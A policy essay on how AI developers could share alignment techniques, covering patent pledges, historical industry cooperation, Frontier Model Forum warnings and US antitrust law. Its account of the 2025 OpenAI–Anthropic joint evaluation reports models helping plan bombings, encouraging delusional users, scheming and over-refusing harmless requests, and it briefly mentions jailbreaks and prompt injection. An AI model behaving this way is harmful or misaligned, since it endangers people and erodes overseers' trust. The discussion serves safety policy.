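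The Open COVID Pledge, which a group of scientists and lawyers launched in spring 2020, let companies offer their patents and copyrights free of charge for work on ending the pandemic. Intel, Microsoft, Amazon and others joined, and the organisers counted more than 250,000 pledged patents. Most came from technology companies, and the big vaccine makers did not join. The standard licence excluded trade secrets. It was to end a year after the World Health Organization declared the pandemic over, and no later than 1 January 2023 unless the owner extended it. As with Tesla's pledge, users didn't have to report anything, so the number of patents doesn't show how much they were used.

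Moderna promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-related patents against other vaccine makers while the pandemic lasted. In March 2022 it limited the promise to 92 poorer countries, and that August it sued Pfizer and BioNTech.

The promise also did little for people who didn't know how to make the vaccine. When the South African company Afrigen set out to copy it in 2021, Moderna didn't help, so Afrigen's scientists worked from published information. By early 2022 they had made small laboratory batches, while Moderna was selling hundreds of millions of doses a year.

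### The carmakers' pollution agreement

In the 1950s, scientists showed that car exhaust was the main cause of smog in Los Angeles. American carmakers responded with a contract in July 1955 to license their pollution-control patents to one another without royalties and exchange technical data. On paper, this was a commons for a safety technology. Time magazine noted that the federal government had encouraged the companies to cooperate.

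But the carmakers had also agreed that no company could publish its development data or offer a finished device to the public unless all the others consented, according to *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (Real, 1973), a federal judge's ruling on later lawsuits. According to The Pop History Dig, a history website, the other companies rebuked Ford when it told the press about an exhaust device in 1957.

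The Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers and their trade association on 10 January 1969, accusing them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls. Fifteen states made similar accusations in the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970). Their main example was a device that sends gases leaking from the engine back to be burned. These gases made up about a quarter of a car's pollution. General Motors had developed the device, the others could use it for free, and it cost the buyer $5 to $10. The states alleged that the companies could have installed it nationwide on 1962 models and that some were willing to, but that all agreed to wait until 1963.

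The companies also allegedly agreed that if an outside inventor licensed a patent to one of them, the others would get equally good terms. An inventor would normally try to sell to whichever carmaker most wanted an advantage over the rest. Under this rule no carmaker could buy an advantage, so outsiders had less reason to invent.

Companies outside the car industry nevertheless seem to have ended one of the delays. California law required exhaust controls on new cars about a year after the state certified two devices. The Pop History Dig describes a trade association memo from March 1964 on how to delay the requirement by a year. In June the state approved four devices, all made by outside companies. By August the carmakers had promised to meet the deadline for 1966 models, and they did so with engine adjustments that Chrysler had known about since 1957.

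The carmakers denied wrongdoing. Their lawyer said he knew of no earlier case against an industry for exchanging technology to solve a public health problem, and Chrysler warned that the suit would discourage the joint research the government wanted.

No court decided whether the carmakers had conspired. *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (C.D. Cal. 1970) records that a grand jury investigated for 18 months without issuing an indictment, and that the companies refused any settlement that admitted liability. The judge approved a settlement without that admission in October 1969. Two years later a congressman published an internal Justice Department memo on the case. According to Mother Jones (2000), it shows that the industry conspired against pollution controls while lying to officials, but a prosecutor's memo gives only one side. When states and cities sued for remedies such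 as fitting controls to older cars, Judge Manuel Real dismissed most of the cases because antitrust law protects competition and could not be used to clean the air. He called the results of the carmakers' cooperation "less than spectacular", but wrote that the cross-licence was legal.

According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), the 1969 version of the settlement stopped the carmakers from sharing confidential information about pollution controls. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) allowed lawful joint research but still banned agreements to delay installing a device. It also ordered the carmakers to license the patents they had pooled before the settlement, royalty-free, to anyone who asked. This change matters for anyone designing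 a commons because the court ended up treating the delay as the offence and made the companies share more widely.

### Why equal terms can remove the reason to be first

An example with invented numbers shows how free sharing can prevent an invention. Suppose that any of four carmakers could develop a cleaner engine for $12 million, and that selling it a year before the others would bring in $30 million, taken equally from the other three. A company working alone would go ahead, to make the $18 million profit and to avoid losing $10 million to a rival that developed the engine first.

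Now suppose the four agree to share the engine for free and launch it on the same day. The inventor would spend $12 million and win no customers. None would have to worry about a rival's engine either, so all four could safely choose not to develop one.

The damage comes from the common launch date, or from any rule that lets the slowest member hold up the rest, not from sharing alone. If the inventor shared the engine but could sell it for six months before the others, it would earn about $15 million and still come out $3 million ahead. Volvo shared its seat belt, but it didn't wait for anyone's consent before putting it in its cars.

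The carmakers had a further reason to wait for one another. Most of the benefit of a cleaner engine goes to people other than the buyer, so the companies worried mainly about regulators. Once one company showed that a device worked, regulators could require all of them to install it. AI developers could face the same temptation to wait, because if one of them announced a cheap way to stop agents from deceiving users, governments might make the others use it.

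American aircraft makers shared patents on nearly equal terms for much longer. During the First World War, the government pushed them into a patent pool to end a dispute between the Wright brothers' company and its rival Glenn Curtiss. *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement* (Bittlingmayer, 1988) explains that members could use almost all of one another's patents for free, but a panel of arbitrators could award royalties for a striking advance. Between 1929 and 1935, members brought 159 patents to the panel, which awarded payment for 51 and refused it for 87.

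The Justice Department sued to break up the aircraft patent pool in 1972, and the pool ended in 1975. In 1973 Donald Baker, then a department official, called it an "insurance arrangement against being out innovated by others". Bittlingmayer doubts that reducing innovation was the pool's main effect, and argues that such a pool need not slow progress if inventors have other effective rewards. He may well be right about aircraft, which had improved enormously by 1933 although the royalties can't have been much of a reward. Inventors other than Wright and Curtiss had received only $360,000 in total by then.

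### Patents on alignment techniques

Frontier developers hold patents, but these seem to matter little for alignment. Several OpenAI patents cover product features such as inserting text into a document or generating computer code. Smaller companies have patented safeguards. Preamble, an AI security firm, has an American patent on ways to stop prompt injection attacks, which hijack a model through instructions in the text it reads. There seems to be no published count of the alignment techniques that frontier developers have patented, and any count would be out of date because patent offices usually keep applications secret for 18 months.

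A patent is a poor way to protect a training method, and keeping the method secret costs less and probably works better. The owner has to publish the method to get the patent, and then can't easily tell whether a competitor is using it, because the training happens inside the competitor's data centres. People can rarely work out from a finished model how it was trained, whereas anyone can take apart a car to look at its seatbelt.

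Publishing a technique provides much of the protection of a patent pledge, because nobody else can then validly patent the same technique. The inventor can still patent it by applying before publication or, in the United States, within a year afterwards. A company that relies on a rival's published technique to train its models therefore takes a small legal risk.

OpenAI partly addressed this risk in 2024 by promising to use its patents only defensively. The promise doesn't protect anyone who threatens OpenAI with a claim, or whose activity "harms us or our users". The second exception is vague enough to cover ordinary competition, so a cautious lawyer might not rely on the promise. An unconditional promise limited to alignment techniques would be clearer, and OpenAI would give up very little by making it.

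### Licences on published safety work

Developers have released some safety materials on very generous terms:

| Material | Licence | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's constitution (Anthropic) and the Model Spec (OpenAI) | CC0, which gives up copyright | Grants no patent rights |
| Petri (Anthropic) and Inspect (UK AI Security Institute) | MIT | Users must keep the copyright notice; doesn't mention patents |
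| Downloadable safety filters (OpenAI, 2025) | Apache 2.0 | Users lose the patent licence if they sue claiming that the filters infringe a patent |
| Llama Guard, first version (Meta, 2023) | Llama 2 Community License | Users may not use it to improve other language models; the largest companies must ask permission |

The licence limits on Llama Guard, Meta's filter for requests and answers, matter most for alignment. A competitor could use the filter to screen its chatbot's answers, but not to score answers while training the chatbot to behave better, because the licence banned using it to improve other models. Meta dropped that ban from its later Llama licences but kept other conditions.

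An open licence on one part of a method may not let others use the whole method. Anyone may use Claude's constitution to train their own models. But in Anthropic's advice-based recipe, Claude rewrites the example answers to fit the constitution, and Anthropic's commercial terms bar customers from using Claude to train competing models. A rival would have to do the rewriting with its own model or get Anthropic's permission.

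### What a pledge could promise

A useful pledge for alignment techniques would have to commit the developer to specific actions, such as publishing each technique by a deadline, releasing the test code and answering other developers' questions. Such a pledge is much harder to enforce than a patent pledge, because a company breaks a patent pledge by filing a public lawsuit but can withhold a technique without outsiders knowing. A government institute or auditor could check for withheld techniques, but only if the company allowed access to its research.

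If several developers made the pledge together, they would need to avoid the carmakers' restrictions. Any member should be able to announce or use a technique without the others' consent, and companies outside the group should get published techniques on the same terms. The inventor could still have a head start if it published a technique on the day it released a model trained with it, because rivals would need time to adapt the technique to their own models. Direct preference optimisation was unusually easy to copy, yet Mistral took seven months to release a model trained with it. A lead of that length may be enough to make being first worthwhile without secrecy.

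## What AI developers share with one another now

Frontier developers publish some of their safety methods. They share a narrower range of material directly with one another, mostly warnings and test results.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What passes between them | Who else sees it | Alignment techniques? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum agreement, March 2025 | Members of the Frontier Model Forum | Warnings about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous abilities | Nobody outside the Forum | No |
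| Joint evaluation, summer 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Results of tests on each other's models | Everyone, through two public reports | Some for testing models, none for training them |
| Research partnership, December 2025 | Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute | Models, data and ideas | Readers of their joint publications | Yes, for monitoring |
| Distillation exchange, April 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Information for spotting attempts to copy their models | Unknown | No |
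| Safety talks, September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Plans for common standards | The public, through press reports | Apparently not |
| Outside evaluators, autumn 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and independent evaluators | Access to internal models and training | Readers of the evaluators' reports | To the evaluators, not to rivals |

### Warnings through the Frontier Model Forum

The Forum's members signed their agreement after their experts and lawyers had spent about a year working out what they could exchange. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, sharing is voluntary and covers three categories:

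- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could make a model unsafe, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data.
- Threats are attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission, including who might be responsible and how they do it.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer networks or operating without human control.

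The Forum had already tried something similar. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published threat reports, the Forum helped notify researchers at other companies.

A company that receives a warning like this learns what to test for but still has to find its own fix. The agreement is also better suited to attacks than to misalignment. The definition of a vulnerability is broad enough to include a model lying to its users unprompted, but the Forum's examples are all things people do to a model.

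Outsiders can't easily judge whether the agreement works, because the Frontier Model Forum describes what members may share but not how many warnings they have sent or how many faults they have fixed as a result. Since sharing is voluntary, a member could use every warning it receives without sending any.

Companies issue some warnings publicly instead. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had discovered an attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it worried cryptographers enough that an emergency review group was formed. A warning sent only to Forum members would have missed most of the people who could respond.

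Companies also use the Forum to share more commercial warnings. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reported in April that the three companies were using the Forum to help detect distillation that breaks their terms of service. Pooling information makes sense because a competitor that spreads its questions across three companies' models may look like an ordinary customer to each of them.

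All three companies lose money if someone copies their models cheaply, so each has a selfish reason to help the others. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence that one of them would share a training method that gave it an advantage over the other two.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results on the same day in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its filters so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved. They exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings.

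*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. The most labour-intensive part used an AI agent built on Claude to play users and simulate situations, starting from 250 prompts. Claude then scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging. The scores for helping with misuse are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones.

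The team found no model "egregiously misaligned", but all of them misbehaved in some tests. When their instructions encouraged them to cooperate, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with planning terrorist attacks and making bombs, often after a simple request. Claude Opus 4 did some of this but resisted more. o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were much more cautious. o3 was sometimes too cautious, scoring high for refusing harmless requests in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

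Anthropic's researchers judged o3 to be at least as well aligned as their own models. They also found that GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 were especially likely to end up encouraging simulated users who seemed delusional.

OpenAI (2025) tested four areas:

| Area | How the Claude models did |
|---|---|
| Following the developer's instructions when a user's conflict with them | Slightly better than o3, and clearly better than OpenAI's other models |
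| Resisting jailbreaks | Less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding false statements | Refused to answer as many as 70% of questions, and were often wrong when they did answer |
| Avoiding scheming | Sonnet 4 and o3 did best, while Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned first |

These results are a poor basis for ranking the companies, and both companies warned against exact comparisons. OpenAI tested Claude with many prompts that its testers had first found by attacking OpenAI's own models, and Claude may have different weaknesses. Anthropic tested Claude with extended reasoning switched off, whereas OpenAI usually left it on.

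The exercise was more useful for finding faults and improving tests. Bowman and colleagues say they learned about limitations in Claude from OpenAI's results, and that testing OpenAI's models helped them improve their own tools, some of which Anthropic was preparing to release publicly. OpenAI says Anthropic's tests covered situations it hadn't focused on, such as a model deciding to report its user's wrongdoing to the press. But OpenAI says the weaknesses Anthropic found mostly matched problems it was already working on, so the main benefit may have been independent confirmation.

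Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had to explain how it trained its models. Anthropic learned that o3 resisted misuse well, but not how to make Claude do the same. It also couldn't run tests that required access to the OpenAI models' private reasoning. OpenAI suggested that reasoning itself makes models safer, a finding a rival could use, but its own results for Opus 4 show that reasoning doesn't always have that effect.

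### Talks about common standards

On 15 September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He saw no need for an antitrust waiver. Asianet Newsable, summarising Bloomberg's report, adds that the talks seemed to be about safety rather than a broader agreement to slow development.

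The companies were also planning an organisation provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a different arrangement in July. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes his proposal as modelled on FINRA, the body that oversees American stockbrokers. The industry would fund the AI body, the federal government would oversee it, and it would begin with voluntary reviews of models before release.

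*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, reports that the White House had considered a joint public and private body. The idea stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed it, and officials told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. The organisation the three companies are planning would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out what the companies' voluntary promises require, and accredit auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it should also test models itself.

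None of these functions requires a company to hand over a training method. A standard can limit how often agents misbehave in tests without specifying how developers must meet the limit. Rules for reporting incidents would help companies exchange warnings, as the Forum already does. Common tests could make alignment techniques easier to share later, because companies would agree on how to tell whether a technique works.

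*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published three days before Lehane spoke, also proposes that companies set common safety standards, as part of a three-step plan. First, each company would give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and on limits to how fast they let AI advance. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes a later passage, where Amodei says companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" while laws are still on the way.

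He expects this to go better if each company has evaluators inside it, because they could check whether the company keeps its promises. The evaluators might also help a commons of techniques, because with an employee's access they could probably tell whether a company was withholding its best method.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still relies on companies adopting what others publish to spread alignment techniques. He also outlines a law based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and a slower pace of development, but his outline does not include a duty to share techniques. Ya Libnan reports that there had been no new laws by the end of November.

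Companies promised under September's White House accord to set best practices, which could include alignment techniques. But they could also keep that promise by discussing only general procedures, such as when to test a model, without saying how they train one.

### Evaluators and government institutes as intermediaries

OpenAI linked its plan for outside evaluators to the accord. It signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The four firms will get access to some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, which can include source code, training data and unfinished models. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators.

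Outside evaluators who work inside an AI company will see training methods that its rivals don't. Amodei names METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as a suitable evaluator for every company. If METR worked inside several companies, it could learn which methods worked best, though it would presumably have to keep the details confidential. It might still be able to tell a company that its checks were weaker than those at other companies.

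Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will study OpenAI's models during training. The work is mainly meant to help OpenAI, but Goodfire will also publish what it discovers. If it publishes its methods as well as its findings, other developers could use techniques it has tried on a frontier model.

Government institutes have played a similar role for longer. The American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and gave OpenAI their findings before the model's release, according to NIST, which housed the American institute. This gave OpenAI a chance to fix problems, but rivals that read the public report learned mostly about the tests.

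The UK's AI Security Institute now also does research with Google DeepMind. According to Isaac and Larter, Google DeepMind agreed in December 2025 to share proprietary models, data and ideas with the institute, and the two planned to publish joint reports. Their joint work includes research on how to monitor a model's chain of thought. This partnership is the clearest way an alignment technique could pass from a company through a government to other developers, though rivals will presumably see only what Google DeepMind agrees to publish.

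An institute can also save duplicated work. If each of five developers tested the other four, as OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other in 2025, they would need 20 evaluations. One institute could test all five models with the same tools, and the results would be easier to compare. OpenAI said afterwards that standard testing software would make such work easier, and that government institutes and other independent evaluators could help provide it.

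Institutes can do this only if they have enough money and skilled staff. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports concern in the industry that the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is short of both. The three companies' new organisation might fill some of the gap, but other companies would have more reason to doubt its neutrality than the institute's, because their competitors would have designed it.

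### Who is left out

Governments, academics and companies outside the Frontier Model Forum don't receive its warnings. The Forum's original mandate was to set up sharing among industry, civil society and government, and the agreement so far covers only part of that.

The planned standards organisation may also start with a small group. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of downloadable models were not expected to be among the first companies it assessed, although it could cover them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that its standards would keep competitors out. Meta may not want to join, because ETV Bharat reports that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products.

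Excluding developers of downloadable models would leave a serious gap, because they need warnings before release even more than companies that can update models on their own servers.

Chinese developers are excluded from the distillation exchange, which targets them. Amodei's plan also leaves them out of the companies' joint standards and would have governments deal with China later. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the proposal an attempt to exclude China from governing AI. The American government has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could carry urgent warnings, but a Chinese company that wanted to make its models more honest would still depend on published research, as DeepSeek did when it adopted constitutional AI.

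## What antitrust law allows

In September 2026 OpenAI said that its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no antitrust waiver. But the director of the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include all three companies, has testified that antitrust worries kept members from even discussing how to counter one threat. Both statements could be accurate, because American law treats some kinds of cooperation very differently from others.

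Suppose Anthropic finds a new way to stop agents from sabotaging their users' work. It could publish the method, send the code privately to OpenAI and Google, or agree with them not to release new agents until all three companies have adopted the method. Publishing is almost certainly legal, and sharing the code privately usually is. An agreement to hold back new agents could be illegal even if the companies have good motives.

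### Publishing, exchanging and agreeing to wait

The main American law is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements "in restraint of trade". A company that decides on its own to publish a method has made no agreement, even if every rival reads it.

A public promise can be riskier. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) cites OpenAI's charter, in which OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other project would presumably have to accept its help, and two rivals would then have agreed that one of them should drop out.

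Courts treat some agreements between companies, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal per se, which means the companies can't defend them by pointing to their benefits. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

Courts would normally judge a private exchange of a training method under the rule of reason. The exchange would have a good chance of passing, because it saves duplicated research and helps weaker developers offer better products. The main danger is that the researchers will share more than the method. A conversation about when to add safety examples during training can easily turn to when the training will finish, and so to when the model will go on sale. A legal analysis on Mondaq places release timing, model capabilities and spending on training close to the legal limit, but treats vulnerabilities,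 incident reports and defensive techniques as more like the technical warnings that companies already exchange about hackers.

A joint pause is much harder to defend. Felstead thinks it might be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could easily see it as a restriction of output, one of the things the Sherman Act was meant to prevent.

Even under the rule of reason, safety might be a weak defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument, because the rule of reason concerns an agreement's effect on competition and does not allow the defence that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that defended a joint pause by saying that racing is dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

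A commons of alignment techniques doesn't require its members to delay using them. But if members agreed not to use a technique until everyone was ready, they would risk an accusation like the one American carmakers faced in 1969, of conspiring to delay pollution controls.

### Laws for joint research

Congress has reduced the antitrust risk of joint research. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 guaranteed that courts would judge joint research under the rule of reason, and Congress extended the act to joint production in 1993. A company that loses an antitrust suit normally pays three times the harm it caused. Under the act, members of a joint venture pay only for the actual harm if they have notified the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission of the venture.

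Felstead thinks well-drafted safety collaborations could qualify, since the law covers experiments, prototype testing and exchanges of research results. A consortium that did new alignment research, much as SEMATECH did chipmaking research, would fit the law well. A commons of existing techniques fits less well, because the law generally doesn't cover agreements that require members to share inventions they made outside the venture. The law also excludes agreements to restrict output.

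Another difficulty is speed. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which supports new legislation, points out that companies need a formal contract before they can notify the government. Researchers who find that a fault affects several companies' models may want to call their counterparts the same day, before a contract is in place.

Companies also used to have general guidance. In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaborations between competitors, with "safety zones" where the agencies would not normally object. One covered joint research that left at least three comparable, independent research efforts outside the collaboration. A collaboration between two frontier developers might have qualified, but a commons of every frontier developer would have left no other frontier developer outside it.

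In December 2024, the agencies withdrew the guidelines, which they called outdated. A company can still ask the Justice Department for a business review of a specific plan, or the FTC for an advisory opinion. Just Security says either process often takes months.

### The cybersecurity precedent

Companies once had similar worries about warning each other of cyberattacks. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint statement to reassure them that antitrust law was no obstacle to legitimate sharing. The statement covered technical information, such as the signs of a particular attack, and not prices, output or business plans.

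The statement couldn't stop private companies or states from suing. Twenty months later, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats and defences. According to Just Security, the act may not have changed much about what was legal, but it made the law far clearer.

Felstead sees some merit in the argument that this act already protects exchanges of relevant research between AI developers. The act would be easier to apply to a jailbreak or an attempt to steal a model than to a training method that makes agents more honest. It is also temporary, and Congress most recently extended it only to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*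 reports that the House version of the annual defence bill would extend it to 2035.

### The 2026 bill

In July 2026 Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill that would create a similar exemption for AI. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* covers six risks:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, distils, develops or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
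- AI substantially helps someone develop or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons.
- AI seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.
- AI substantially reduces people's ability to oversee, control or shut it down, for example by deceiving them.
- AI improves itself, or helps improve other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these harms.
- Someone gains unauthorised access to AI, creating a substantial risk of these harms or benefiting one of the four countries.

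The bill would protect companies that share information or assistance relating to these risks with one another, including software, data, hardware and staff. It would also protect agreements to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI to reduce the risks. This second protection goes well beyond the 2015 act, because such agreements are the hardest kind to defend under current law.

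Before a joint delay, the companies would have to tell the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, in writing, which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict. They wouldn't need permission or have to wait for a reply, and the department would have to keep the notice secret. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a summary of the bill from Senator Adam Schiff's office, says notice is required before "any coordinated action", but the bill requires it only for delays and other limits. Companies could exchange technical methods without telling the government.

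If someone sued them, the companies would have to prove it was more likely than not that they had acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce a covered risk. "Exclusively" allows other purposes only if they are an insubstantial part of what the companies did. A company that received information would have to use it for security and have reasonable internal controls to limit its use for anything else. The protection for exchanging information doesn't cover price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost data.

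The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop the cooperation by showing that it would probably increase the covered risks overall. The risks might increase, for instance, if the most careful developers paused together and a careless one took the lead.

### Whether an alignment method would qualify

A test for sabotage would probably qualify, as would a monitor that catches agents hiding their actions, because both help people keep control of AI. A method that stops a chatbot from flattering its users probably wouldn't, since flattery has little to do with any of the six risks. Honesty training is harder to classify. The bill mentions deception, but mainly as a way for AI to escape oversight, and many lies that annoy customers don't threaten human control.

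The exclusive-purpose requirement could be a bigger problem. Honesty training, like RLHF, could make models easier to sell as well as better behaved. Two companies that exchanged such a method would have to persuade a court that improving their products was at most an insubstantial part of their reason for doing so.

The company receiving the method would also struggle to limit its use. It can keep a report about an attempted theft inside its security team, but once it has trained a model with a rival's method, every customer benefits. A court might accept this as an unavoidable side effect of making the model safer, but a cautious lawyer probably wouldn't rely on that.

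The bill would therefore most clearly protect work with little commercial value, which companies already have the least reason to withhold. A company could still share a more valuable method privately under the rule of reason, or publish it and avoid the antitrust question.

### The bill's progress

The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee as S. 5105, according to *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026) on wtfvote.us, an independent legislative tracker. Its sponsors, Schiff and Banks, had already tried a faster route on 13 July, when they filed a similar text as an amendment to the Senate's defence bill. That amendment, included in the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026), protected companies that exchanged information to coordinate a delay. The later bill also explicitly protects the agreement to delay.

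The next day, a vote to begin debating the defence bill failed, and MeriTalk reports that the Senate still hadn't taken up the bill by November. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the legislation earlier in the year.

By 3 December the exemption hadn't become law, and Congress hadn't finished the defence bill. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) describes efforts to amend the bill to limit chip exports. Lau, Frame and colleagues say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that House leaders of both parties supported these efforts. The antitrust exemption could still have passed as part of the bill too. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress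 where Democrats control both houses.

### Whether companies need an exemption

The best evidence that legal fears deter cooperation is the testimony of Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, which Just Security quotes. He said members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to talking about how to identify distillation, and hadn't talked at all about how to counter it. Just Security adds that employees of leading developers often say privately that company lawyers are a central reason the developers don't cooperate more.

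Meserole is in a good position to know, but his example is about distillation. To counter it, companies might agree to refuse service to certain customers, which could look like a boycott. Such an agreement raises harder legal questions than exchanging a training method, so his testimony is weak evidence that antitrust law keeps companies from sharing alignment techniques.

Felstead suggests that legal fear might also explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025, but the companies could equally have wanted to hide unreleased products from a competitor. Just Security acknowledges that rivalry also limits cooperation. Its authors advised the bill's sponsors, so they aren't neutral. A supporter quoted in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) argues that with the legal risk gone, companies would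 "lose the excuse for staying silent". The bill would have that benefit even if the companies have been exaggerating the risk.

Antitrust officials are mostly unconvinced that companies need an exemption. According to Mondaq, Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law could allow developers to cooperate on safety and said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, said that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security.

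These assurances have limits, because an official can't promise that a private company or a state won't sue. OpenAI's statement that it needs no waiver is more persuasive, since OpenAI would pay the damages if it were wrong. But its talks were apparently about safety standards, so the statement doesn't show that a joint slowdown would be legal.

Most of the disagreement is therefore about delays. Even supporters of the bill think existing law probably allows some technical sharing, but they want certainty. Official guidance could provide much of that certainty, though not all. In September, the Justice Department was reportedly considering updated guidance.

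For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts in November whether companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities should get special legal protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One wanted "prompt (!)" replies to companies that ask for a business review. Another worried that if agencies began weighing safety against competition, they would soon have to weigh other social goals. At least one was open to an exemption.

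The Chamber doesn't report how many experts answered, and it printed only some of their comments. It also asked about slowing releases rather than sharing methods, which the experts would probably find less troubling.

### Safety as cover for a cartel

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, has a different worry, which is that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption could protect the leading companies from new competitors. Mondaq quotes him as saying that the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging". His scepticism carries some weight because he isn't hostile to all cooperation between rivals, having voted against withdrawing the 2000 guidelines. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

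Established companies have misused safety rules before. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential American fire safety code. They recruited hundreds of people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic at its annual meeting. A plastic conduit maker sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the steel companies weren't immune from antitrust law.

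AI companies could do something similar with less effort. If the leading developers agreed on a safety test that costs $20 million to run, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue could easily afford it, but a start-up with $40 million would have to spend half its revenue. The test might be worth the money, but the developers that chose it would have a reason not to look for a cheaper one.

A joint delay could also be profitable. If three companies have similar models ready, each normally has to release its own quickly or lose customers. By waiting together, they could keep selling their old models at the old prices, and the public couldn't read the notice explaining why. The bill's supporters can reply that the companies would have to prove their purpose if anyone sued. But outsiders can hardly sue over a delay they don't know about, so enforcement would depend largely on the Justice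 Department.

These objections don't apply to a method a company publishes, because a start-up can use it on the same day as everyone else. They apply somewhat to private exchanges. If leading developers shared their best safety methods only with one another, a start-up might fail a safety standard because it didn't have them. A commons that admitted any developer on the same terms would avoid most of this problem.

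### European law

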